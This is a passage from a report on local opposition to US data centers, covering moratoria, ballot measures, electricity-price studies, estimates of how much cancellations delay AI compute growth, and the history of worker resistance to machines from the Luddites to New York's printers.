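Gas turbines and large backup generators usually need air permits from a state or county agency. The agency normally has to grant the permit if the equipment meets emission limits, so opponents are more likely to win delays or cleaner equipment than a refusal. A data center can also start running before its turbines have permits. In 2024 xAI built a data center in Memphis in 122 days and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, after the site had been running for most of a year.

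Many towns control water directly because they own the local utility. One municipal authority stopped offering water and sewer service to new data centers at the unanimous request of the towns that govern it, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Electricity is harder for towns to control because states usually regulate it. When Eagan, Minnesota, put a moratorium on large electrical service, a developer sued, arguing that only the state utility commission could regulate demand for power.

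Residents can also oppose the tax breaks that make a site attractive. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent of voters backed a rule requiring the city to hold a public vote before creating large tax incremental districts, which use the extra property tax from a development to pay for its roads and pipes.

That rule was an initiative, in which voters write a new law. In a referendum, they accept or overturn a decision the council has already made. Local campaigns need far fewer signatures than statewide ones. Opponents of a $6 billion data center in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 to challenge its rezoning, while a proposed statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

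Officials and courts can still keep a question off the ballot. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a tax incentive for a data center was not subject to a referendum. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data center rules were too weak forced a referendum on them. The council repealed the rules instead of holding the vote, and the mayor pointed out that it could pass them again at its next meeting.

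Residents of Prince William County, Virginia, tried several of these methods against the Digital Gateway, a plan for data centers on about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. In 2022 they started petitions to recall two county supervisors. Neither was recalled, but one resigned and the other, who chaired the board, lost her party's primary in 2023 to an opponent of the project. The outgoing board approved the rezoning anyway that December. Opponents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearings. A procedural ruling like this does not stop a county from holding a new vote.

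### Why towns choose a pause over a ban

In many states a town cannot completely shut out a lawful use of land, a practice courts call exclusionary zoning. Lawyers writing for Legal 500 say a permanent ban on data centers would almost certainly fail on this ground. A moratorium is easier to defend because it is temporary. Courts generally accept a pause of up to about 12 months while a council studies the subject and writes rules.

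Denver had no rules specific to data centers, so in May 2026 its council voted unanimously to stop taking data center applications for a year while a working group prepared rules. According to Colorado Politics' *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months* (2026), 69 local governments had active moratoria by then. The pause did not affect a data center already under construction in the city, but its owner's two planned sites would have to follow the new rules.

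Few courts have ruled on data center moratoria. Developers can argue that a council lacked the legal power to adopt one or skipped a required step such as public notice. Many courts also refuse to let a council suspend an ordinance by passing a resolution, which is less formal. Developers can also challenge a moratorium as too vague, for example if its definition of a data center covers a local business's server room. Other possible grounds are that it lasts too long or that the council never did the study meant to justify it.

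Developers who have already spent money on a project have a stronger case against a moratorium. The US Constitution bars governments from taking property without compensation, and stopping a half-built project may count as a taking. In some states, owning the land and holding a permit does not protect a developer that has not started physical work. Companies have sued Hill County, Texas, and the city of Urbana, Ohio, in federal court, and lawyers expect disputes over when a developer's rights become protected.

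Courts defer more to a council that sets general rules than to a board that rejects one application, because the board has to base its decision on evidence. A court can overturn a refusal that rests on speculation or neighbors' unsupported complaints. It is less likely to overturn a moratorium for that reason, so opponents with little technical evidence may do better by asking for one.

| Place | Measure in 2026 | Expected end |
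|---|---|---|
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four months, from August | December 2026 |
| Denton, Texas | 90 days | About March 2027 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days, after an 18-month version failed in a tied vote | About March 2027 |
| Denver, Colorado | 12 months, from May | May 2027 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Extension of an existing moratorium | June 2027 |
| Aurora, Colorado | Pause in part of the city | September 2027 or when new rules are ready |

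These pauses expire within about a year unless councils renew them, as Edmond's did in November. Some have no immediate effect. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10 although nobody had applied to build one there.

### What residents object to

Electricity bills are the top concern in polls, but people raise many others at public hearings. Water is a common one because many data centers cool their servers by evaporating it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly 0.1 percent of what public water systems supply. But a single large site with evaporative cooling can use as much water as a town. A citizens' commission in Fort Worth, Texas, recommended requiring closed-loop systems,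 which reuse their water. These systems often need more electricity, so they can add to concerns about power.

Data center noise comes from cooling fans and generators that may run day and night. Ordinary noise limits give little weight to low-frequency sound, which travels far and passes through walls. The Fort Worth commission proposed a pilot study of low-frequency noise.

The sites also take up a lot of land. A plan in Brighton, Colorado, called for eight buildings on 155 acres near homes. The city's rules did not adequately define a data center or specify what one had to provide, and the council backed a one-year moratorium the same night the developer withdrew, according to CBS News' *Colorado city council backs year-long data center moratorium after proposed project withdrawn*.

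Data centers cause air pollution through distant power plants and, increasingly, through turbines and generators on site. Harvard researchers examined 403 large US data centers and estimated that they used about 2 percent of the country's electricity, more than half of it from fossil fuels. Their estimate of the resulting emissions was three times earlier figures, according to Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026). The researchers inferred power use from floor area and permits because operators rarely publish it.

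Some opponents object to AI itself, and quieter fans or closed cooling loops do not address that objection. At a council meeting in Aurora, a resident who had spoken of clean water and air asked, "how can AI possibly be more important than that?"

### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

Data centers can raise one part of a household's electricity bill and lower another. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first, so extra demand brings more expensive plants into use and raises the wholesale price that utilities pay for power. Households also pay a share of the fixed costs of plants, power lines and substations. That share falls if the grid has room for a large new customer. Otherwise, the effect depends on who pays for the expansion.

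Cornell University researchers published estimates of wholesale electricity prices and infrastructure costs in *Nature Energy* on November 9, 2026, covering four large US power grids from 2020 to 2025 and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. They estimated that in 2025 data centers raised wholesale prices by almost 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by nearly 17 percent around Dallas, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026). New York, which has fewer data centers, saw no significant change.

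The researchers also attributed $8.25 billion of the grids' infrastructure costs in 2025 to data centers. Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* reports that data centers paid $3.12 billion of this, or 38 percent, and other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. Grids often divide these costs according to past consumption, which is zero for a data center that is still being planned.

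The four grids serve roughly 170 million people, so $5.13 billion comes to about $30 a person for the year. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion of infrastructure costs but paid more than $16 billion. Data centers' $5.13 billion share would explain only about two-fifths of that gap, even if households had covered all of it.

CBS reports that some rural and poorer residents faced cost increases 76 percent larger than those of city residents. Kantra, citing the university's own news service, instead reports that the share of rural households spending more than 6 percent of their income on energy rose 76 percent more than the urban share. In that case, the figure would reflect how many households are under strain, not how much their bills rose.

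Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found the opposite effect on bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* estimated that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent. Capacity grew by 160 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the average customer's state, which implies a 6 percent fall in rates. Two of the three economists work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets most of its money from the electricity industry.

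Companies may build data centers in states where power is cheap, so a simple comparison of states would hide any price increases the data centers cause. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers would go. Their method assumes that, after accounting for a state's population and economic output, those highways affect electricity prices only through data centers. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor, although they used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. They also warn that a shortage of new power supply could reverse the result.

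Three other teams found small increases or none they could measure. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulated the wholesale market hour by hour with and without data centers and concluded that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania compared prices at 42 utilities and estimated an extra $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared household bills in ZIP codes with and without a data center and found a difference of about 90 cents a month, which was not statistically significant.

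| Research | Period | What it measured | Estimated effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | Residential rates by state | Lower, by about 6 percent for the average customer |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | To 2024 | Household bills by ZIP code | About $0.90 a month higher, not significant |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania team, in Market Business News | 2020–2025 | Residential prices at 42 utilities | About 4 percent of the total price rise |
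| Kay and colleagues | 2021–2025 | Wholesale prices nationwide | 2 to 6 percent higher |
| Cornell team, in CBS News | 2025 | Wholesale prices by region | Up to about 20 percent higher |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Wholesale power is only one part of a household bill, so a 20 percent rise in its price adds much less than 20 percent to the total. National averages also hide the regions where supply is tight. The research that found lower or unchanged bills ends in 2024, before residential prices rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025. In Virginia, which has the most data centers, price rises were close to the national average up to 2024, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that residential prices there had risen more than 13 percent in a year.

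The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, commissioned the consulting firm E3 to review more than ten studies. E3 found no historical evidence that data centers were driving up residential electricity costs. But it attributed to them about half of a recent jump in capacity prices in PJM, the grid that covers 13 states and Washington, DC, according to the coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence* (2026). Capacity prices, the fees that power plants receive for being available in the future, rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day between two successive PJM auctions. Because these fees depend on forecasts of demand, households can pay for data centers that haven't been built yet.

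Households are also at risk if the forecasts are wrong. Brattle, a consulting firm, modeled one very large new customer under dozens of scenarios. The customer cut other customers' rates by about 6 percent in the best case and raised them by about 9 percent in the worst, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The result depended mainly on spare grid capacity, the rules on what large customers pay, and whether the customer arrived as promised.

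Residents who blame data centers for most of the past rise in their electricity bills are probably wrong, except in a few regions. Their fear about future bills is more reasonable. Kay and colleagues project that wholesale electricity prices could rise by 20 percent by 2028 with a moderate build-out, and by 50 percent if companies build everything they have proposed and use it heavily.

### Aurora, Colorado

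Vantage Data Centers planned a 500-megawatt data center called Trident near homes in northeast Aurora, a city next to Denver. It would have been the largest announced data center in Colorado and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates, according to OutFront Magazine (2026). The zoning allowed it without special approval.

In August 2026 Aurora's city council rejected a six-month moratorium, with Mayor Mike Coffman casting the deciding vote. It gave the city manager 35 days to develop new rules instead. Coffman then visited the Trident site and changed his mind. He backed a moratorium in October, but it failed 6–5, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council refuses to reconsider vote for moratorium on data centers*.

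Vantage offered to look at sites farther from homes if the council held off on new rules for 90 days, and Coffman refused. A moratorium would not have stopped Trident, because the company's application was already in the queue (Denver7's *Vantage asks Aurora to freeze new data center rules*).

Vantage abandoned the site on November 23 without a legal order. Residents had filed 171 pages of public comments in three weeks, the mayor had turned against the project, and the council was discussing an end to sales tax incentives for data centers. It is unclear which of these mattered most.

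The same evening, the council unanimously passed a moratorium covering much of the city until September 30, 2027, or until new rules are ready. The moratorium does not cover the undeveloped land to the east, which city documents describe as suitable for data centers. Because the council passed it as a resolution, a developer could argue that it cannot suspend an ordinance.

Within days, residents learned that Microsoft wanted to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet in the same part of the city. OutFront Magazine reported that Microsoft had applied hours before the moratorium took effect, but city documents described in CBS News' *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers* (2026) show that it first applied in October and revised its application on November 20. The city began its formal review on November 23, hours before the vote.

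Microsoft's building would have about a quarter of Trident's floor space, and neighbors want to know whether the company plans more buildings there. Aurora's residents clearly changed what companies will build near their homes. Their effect on total data center capacity is much less certain, since Vantage could still build Trident's capacity on the land to the east or in another state.

### Ballot measures and statewide pauses

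By November 4, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers in 2026, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, according to Ballotpedia's count in Greenwood's article. The 46 exceed the 38 restrictions approved in November because they include votes from earlier in the year and rejections of proposals that would have helped developers. Supporters' one win was in North Dakota, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026).

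The measures vary widely in force. Some ban or pause data centers, while others limit energy use, require a public vote on each project, or only give officials nonbinding advice. Residents tend to put data centers on the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the 46 wins do not show how the country's thousands of other towns would vote.

Statewide measures cover far more land than local ones but have been harder to win. Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. After the veto, opponents in many states turned to local ballots, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

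In July 2026, New York adopted the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers, a one-year pause that gives officials time to write rules protecting residents and the environment (CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Governor Kathy Hochul imposed it by executive order, and it applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more. Because it is not a statute, a governor can lift it without the legislature's agreement. It will expire in July 2027 unless it is extended.

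Texas matters more for AI because Kay and colleagues expect it to overtake Virginia by 2030 as the state with the most data center power demand. Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor in January 2027, has promised to turn Greg Abbott's pause on grid approvals and environmental permits into a formal moratorium. She could continue the pause by order, but the legislature would have to pass a statutory moratorium.

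Abbott's two steps reinforce each other. A developer who cannot get a grid connection may install gas turbines on site, but large turbines need air permits.

### How developers respond

Developers often withdraw and look elsewhere instead of suing. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Denver7 that after a moratorium the jobs and tax revenue "move to other communities". He was warning Aurora, but his remark also suggests that the industry expects to build the same capacity elsewhere. Local business groups and construction unions often take the developers' side. In Denver, a pipefitters' union opposed the moratorium because data centers provide work and apprenticeships.

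Companies have also offered money and guarantees. Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the White House pledge on electricity costs in March. Microsoft has also promised not to seek local property tax breaks, according to AEI, a free-market think tank. Microsoft and Google endorsed the Ratepayer Protection Act, the Republican bill that stalled in the Senate, though Latitude Media reports that the Data Center Coalition did not.

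Data centers can raise household electricity costs even when developers pay for power lines. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) modeled data center growth in Texas and found that most of the increase in household costs came through wholesale prices. Developers can reduce that effect by adding new supply or by using less power when the grid is under strain. The Cornell team calculated that cutting use during 22 peak hours a year could reduce the need for grid upgrades.

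Generating power on site lets a data center avoid the queue for a grid connection and can keep some costs off other customers' bills. It also brings turbines, fumes and noise closer to neighbors, and opponents can contest the air permit it requires.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland restricted data centers mainly because it was short of power. Data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. In late 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider a data center's location and whether it could supply its own power before connecting it. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then effectively stopped new data center connections around Dublin and expected the halt to last until 2028.

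Ireland's de facto moratorium on new grid connections for data centers around Dublin ended early. In December 2025 the energy regulator agreed to new connections if data centers provide generation or storage to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also meet 80 percent of their yearly consumption from new Irish renewable sources. Local opposition had less success than the moratorium in blocking data centers. South Dublin's council voted in 2022 to ban new ones, but the national government ordered it to reverse the ban.

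Local politics has limited data center construction in the Netherlands. Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers in July 2019. A year later Amsterdam let building resume in selected areas, with a limit on total growth and stricter efficiency rules. Meta later proposed a very large data center in Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people. The council approved it in December 2021, but a local party that opposed it won the most seats in the election the following March. Meta dropped the plan that summer.

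The dispute also led to a national halt on the largest data centers in February 2022. Permanent rules replaced it in 2024, barring new hyperscale sites everywhere except two areas in the north where large technology companies had already built.

In Ireland and the Netherlands, temporary halts gave way to rules on where data centers can go or how they get their power. Many American moratoria are meant to end the same way. But Ireland and the Netherlands each have one national grid operator and a government that can set rules nationwide, while in the United States a developer facing strict new rules in Colorado can still apply in Wyoming.

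## How much delay blocked data centers could cause

Several organizations count the data centers that local opposition blocks or delays, but these counts do not measure how much the opposition delays frontier AI. That delay depends on how much of the affected capacity developers fail to replace and how fast the rest of their computing power grows.

### What the counts include

The research firm Data Center Watch tracks local campaigns against data centers. Its *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gave a total of at least $156 billion for all of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion. Fortune reports that active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, and the number reached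 843 in the second.

These figures show how far opposition has spread, but they overstate the capacity lost because they count a project delayed by six months together with one that is never built. The firm's first report, in 2025, separated the two. Of $64 billion in projects affected over two years, $18 billion (28 percent) was blocked and the rest delayed.

Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, pointed out further limits of that first report. It noted that permitting and regulatory changes caused many of the delays, that several large projects on the blocked list had met no local opposition, and that one developer had withdrawn a proposal and filed a similar one nearby. Projects can also go ahead after losing a local vote. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune.

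Counts that include only cancellations come closer to measuring lost capacity, but they differ. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that about $130 billion of investment was canceled in the third quarter after sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 canceled projects worth $64 billion in the same quarter. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five and could still apply elsewhere.

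Heatmap compares its total for canceled projects in the first nine months of 2026, at least $260 billion, with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year. The two figures cover different periods, because developers spend a project's value over several years. If the canceled projects would have taken five years to build and equip, the lost spending is about $52 billion a year, or 6.5 percent of $800 billion, rather than the nearly one third obtained by dividing the two totals.

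Developers would never have built some of the canceled projects anyway. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, considered only about 35 percent of the planned US data center pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*.

### How much capacity is late for other reasons

Many data centers would open late even without local opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 to open late or not at all. Sightline blamed power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. It did not separate these causes, so its estimate does not show how much of the delay comes from opposition.

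In July the energy data firm Currence gave the same 30 to 50 percent range, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). Currence's other main figures also match Sightline's, so its estimate is probably not independent. Currence added that more than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its completion date. Opposition ended far fewer projects that year. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports 25 cancellations, with a combined demand of at least 4.7 gigawatts. Power, equipment and construction problems therefore probably explain much of the delay.

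SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a model of the data center industry, disputes the claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 is late. It found serious delays at some sites, including one for Oracle that it now expects in 2029, but others were on time. It forecast that CoreWeave, a company that rents AI computing to developers, would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, the same figure the company had given investors.

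Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, which draws on satellite images, reports that US developers began building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down from a record 11.7 in the second. That was 55 percent more than a year earlier, and in October they started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. About 58 gigawatts are under construction, compared with 65 already operating. If opposition is reducing total construction, the effect is still too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

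### The arithmetic of a one-time loss

Suppose developers' computing power multiplies by *g* each year and opposition removes a share *f* of it. Developers are left with 1 − *f* of what they would have had. They catch up with that earlier level once growth has multiplied what remains by 1/(1 − *f*), so the delay is:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If opposition removed 20 percent of that compute, the delay would be ln(1/0.8) / ln(5), where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 0.223 / 1.609, or 0.139 years, about 1.7 months.

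| Yearly growth in compute | Delay if 10% is lost | Delay if 20% is lost | Delay if 50% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, as in training the largest models | 0.8 months | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 3.3-fold, as in the world's AI chips | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 7.0 months |
| 2.5-fold, a slower build-out | 1.4 months | 2.9 months | 9.1 months |

Even the loss of half of all compute costs less than a year, because fast growth soon makes up for it.

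The 2026 cancellations allow a rough estimate of *f*. Cleanview estimates that the data centers started this year will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Developers started 38 gigawatts in the last 12 months, so a gigawatt costs at least $26 billion. At that price, Heatmap's $260 billion in canceled projects amounts to at most 10 gigawatts. Only about 60 percent of projects disclose a value, so the true total could be nearer 17 gigawatts.

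If all 17 would otherwise have been built alongside the 58 now under construction, opposition has removed a little over a fifth of the new capacity. Assuming this reduces frontier compute by a fifth, the delay is about two to three months. If only 35 percent of the canceled projects were credible, as Bernstein estimated for the whole pipeline, the delay falls to three to six weeks. The estimate would be too low if many of the announced values leave out the cost of chips, since the same money would then pay for more capacity.

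The November elections could increase the loss. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, and those states hold 41 percent of planned US capacity. If developers lost 41 percent of their compute and replaced none of it, the delay would be about four to seven months. The real effect should be smaller, since most of the pledges would not affect projects already under construction.

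Epoch AI found that large data centers took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, so blocking one in 2026 may not reduce anyone's compute until 2028.

### Slower growth year after year

A one-time loss of compute causes a fixed delay, but the delay from a lasting cut in the growth rate keeps getting longer. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 2.9 years to increase a hundredfold. At threefold growth, it takes about 4.2 years, or 16 months longer. For a tenfold increase, the delay is about eight months.

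Opponents would find it much harder to slow compute growth from fivefold to threefold a year. Developers would have to end each year with 40 percent less compute than they would otherwise have reached from the same starting point. One wave of cancellations cannot do that, because opposition would have to block a similar share of each new and larger round of construction. A national limit or a permanent shortage of sites is therefore a more likely cause than a series of town council votes.

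### Whether blocked projects move

The delays above assume that developers replace none of the blocked capacity. If they rebuild a share *r* of it elsewhere on time, the loss falls from *f* to *f* × (1 − *r*). With fivefold annual growth, a 20 percent loss causes a delay of about 12 days if developers rebuild three-quarters of the lost capacity on time.

Industry representatives, such as Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, say that blocked projects move elsewhere. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* also describes restrictions pushing developers toward friendlier places.

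Developers can move more easily if they generate power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Patrizio reports that projects generating some or all of their own electricity make up fewer than 10 percent of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity.

Suitable sites seem to be getting scarcer. In February, Innis (2026) reported in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* that data center vacancies in North America had reached a record low, so developers that lose a site have little empty space to rent in the meantime. According to Hindustan Times, the Financial Times found that more than 1,000 US communities had tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions on data centers in 2026. A developer that moves a rejected project to a neighboring town may soon face the same opposition there.

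Developers who move projects abroad also face opposition. It has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, according to an estimate by the consulting firm STL Partners cited in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. The article also says that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites. The Straits Times' opinion piece *The great data centre slowdown has begun* reports that residents have opposed data centers in Tokyo's suburbs, Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia. It predicts that the build-out will continue, but more slowly and at greater cost.

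So far the construction data favors the industry's view, since starts in October were near their record despite the third-quarter cancellations. But developers secured the sites for those projects earlier, so the data doesn't show how easily a developer that loses a site now can find another one with power.

### Training, customers and better algorithms

The delay also depends on which uses of compute a developer cuts. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and users. If it lost 20 percent of the total and took all of that from users, research would continue at the same pace, but capacity for users would fall by 40 percent and revenue would probably suffer. If it took the whole loss from research instead, research compute would fall by 40 percent. With fivefold growth, that would delay research by 3.8 months, more than twice as long as an even cut would.

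A developer racing to release a better model has a reason to protect its research from a chip shortage, at least while investors are patient. It may also be able to pass part of the shortage on to smaller firms by outbidding them for chips.

Better algorithms could shorten the delay. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute, effective compute grows 15-fold a year rather than fivefold. The delay from a 20 percent loss then falls from 1.7 months to one month. A lasting drop in compute growth from fivefold to threefold would then delay a hundredfold increase in effective compute by less than five months instead of 16.

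But if a shortage of compute also slows the search for better algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model, the delay will be longer than these figures suggest. Its length probably depends more on how strongly algorithmic progress relies on compute than on whether opponents blocked $64 billion or $130 billion of projects last quarter.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful missing data is how much of the blocked capacity developers replace, and how late the replacements open. To collect it, researchers would have to follow each canceled project for two or three years and record whether and when the same developer or customer opened similar capacity elsewhere.

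Cleanview's monthly data could show results sooner. If construction starts fall in the nine states with promised or actual pauses and rise by the same amount elsewhere, opposition is moving data centers to other states. If starts fall in those nine states without rising elsewhere, opposition is probably reducing the total, unless interest rates or chip supplies changed at the same time. Researchers would need several quarters of data because large sites can distort a single month. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's capacity.

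Analysts would need to record what each late project was waiting for, such as a permit, a grid connection, a transformer or a loan. Without that record, estimates of late capacity will keep combining delays caused by opposition with delays that would have happened anyway.

The most direct test of whether opposition is slowing AI is how fast the leading developers' own compute grows. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If it only doubled in 2028 while chips sat in storage and local disputes held up planned sites, that would be strong evidence that opposition had started to limit its growth. Satellite images can also help track capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method, while SemiAnalysis sells access to its model.

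## Worker resistance to machines since the Luddites

Workers resisted machines long before people opposed data centers. Some wanted to keep a machine out, while others wanted to slow its adoption so that people already in the trade could keep their jobs, or to bargain for a share of the money it saved. So a union that accepts a machine in return for pay has failed only if its goal was to keep the machine out.

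### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, usually at night, and sent threats in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. Smaller outbreaks continued until 1816.

The Luddites' aims differed by region. Hobsbawm argues in *The machine breakers* that those in Nottinghamshire and neighboring counties attacked machines to force wage concessions from employers. They had no particular objection to the stocking frame, which their trade had used for two centuries. They broke about 1,000 frames in the first year. E. P. Thompson reports in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that most employers then agreed to better rates, and that wages rose by as much as two shillings a week. The attacks worked as a bargaining tactic, but only partly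 and for a short time.

Elsewhere the Luddites wanted to get rid of the machines. One letter that the historian Adrian Randall quotes threatened "to Destroy both Dressing Machines and Steam looms", whoever owned them. Yorkshire's croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth by hand, had already turned to the law. Cloth workers petitioned Parliament to enforce a 1551 statute banning the gig mill, a machine that did part of the finishing work, but Parliament repealed the statute in 1809.

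In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. By Thompson's figures, Yorkshire went from 5 gig mills in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and from about 100 mechanical shears to more than 1,400. By then about a third of the croppers had no work. The croppers failed to stop the machines, and if they slowed their spread at all, they did so only briefly.

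### The Swing riots of 1830

Farm laborers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines in 1830 in the name of the mythical Captain Swing. Threshing by hand provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth counted more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

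Caprettini and Voth found riots in 26.1 percent of the parishes with threshing machines and 13.6 percent of those without. This comparison alone cannot show that the machines caused the riots, partly because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil to predict where the machines would be. Early machines paid off only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, though they had been no calmer before then.

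This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 more riots for each additional machine, which looks too high because the average parish had 0.3. The researchers counted machines from newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, which missed most of them. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had an advertisement for one. If the researchers counted about one machine in nine, the effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. The evidence that machines caused unrest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they caused.

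The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near industrial towns, where laborers could more easily find other work.

Whether the riots delayed the machines is less certain. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé claimed in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and they judged the laborers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. The abstract of the 2017 working paper version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* supported them, reporting that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The version published in 2020 does not repeat this finding and tests only whether machines caused riots. The omission does not refute the claim, but the case for a long delay now rests mainly on Hobsbawm and Rudé.

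Farmers also had their own reasons to do without the machines, because labor was cheap and farmers paid the local taxes that supported unemployed laborers in winter. Some magistrates in Norfolk advised farmers to give the machines up, until the government in London rebuked such concessions. Divisions among the authorities helped the laborers, as divided parties later helped the anti-nuclear movements that Kolb compared. Courts still sentenced 252 rioters to death, of whom 19 were hanged, and the government transported nearly 500 to Australia.

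### The West Coast docks, 1960

In October 1960 the union of West Coast dockworkers gave up its right to obstruct machines. Its rules had limited the weight of each load, fixed the size of work gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods and use labor-saving devices. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines cut the men's hours, and paid for benefits such as early retirement.

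FoundSF's local history *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the union's leaders had concluded they could not resist new technology indefinitely. It estimates that the industry saved about $200 million over the life of the agreement. By that estimate, the $29 million fund cost employers about a seventh of their savings, though dockworkers also won wage increases.

The agreement's pay guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered. It left out casual and partially registered workers, who had the least protection when work declined. In July 1971, after the agreement had expired, 12,000 dockworkers walked out, and a court ordered them back to work, according to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, nevertheless judged in 1979 that the men's setback had been temporary, as quoted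 in the trade publication AJOT. He was hardly neutral, since he had taken part in the negotiations.

### New York's printers, 1962 to 1974

New York's newspaper printers slowed automation for more than a decade. Freeman (2000), in *Working-Class New York*, writes that their union, Local 6, had a virtual veto over new equipment. In December 1962 the union struck four newspapers, and the owners of the others locked out their staff. The shutdown lasted 114 days. Publishers won the right to set some type from punched tape, but agreed to limit its use strictly, lay off no one because of it, and share the savings.

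The union could also stop a machine by asking for too much money. The New York Post gave up a typesetting computer after the union demanded half the wage savings, according to Time's *Unions*. In 1965, publishers bargained away their right to further kinds of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*.

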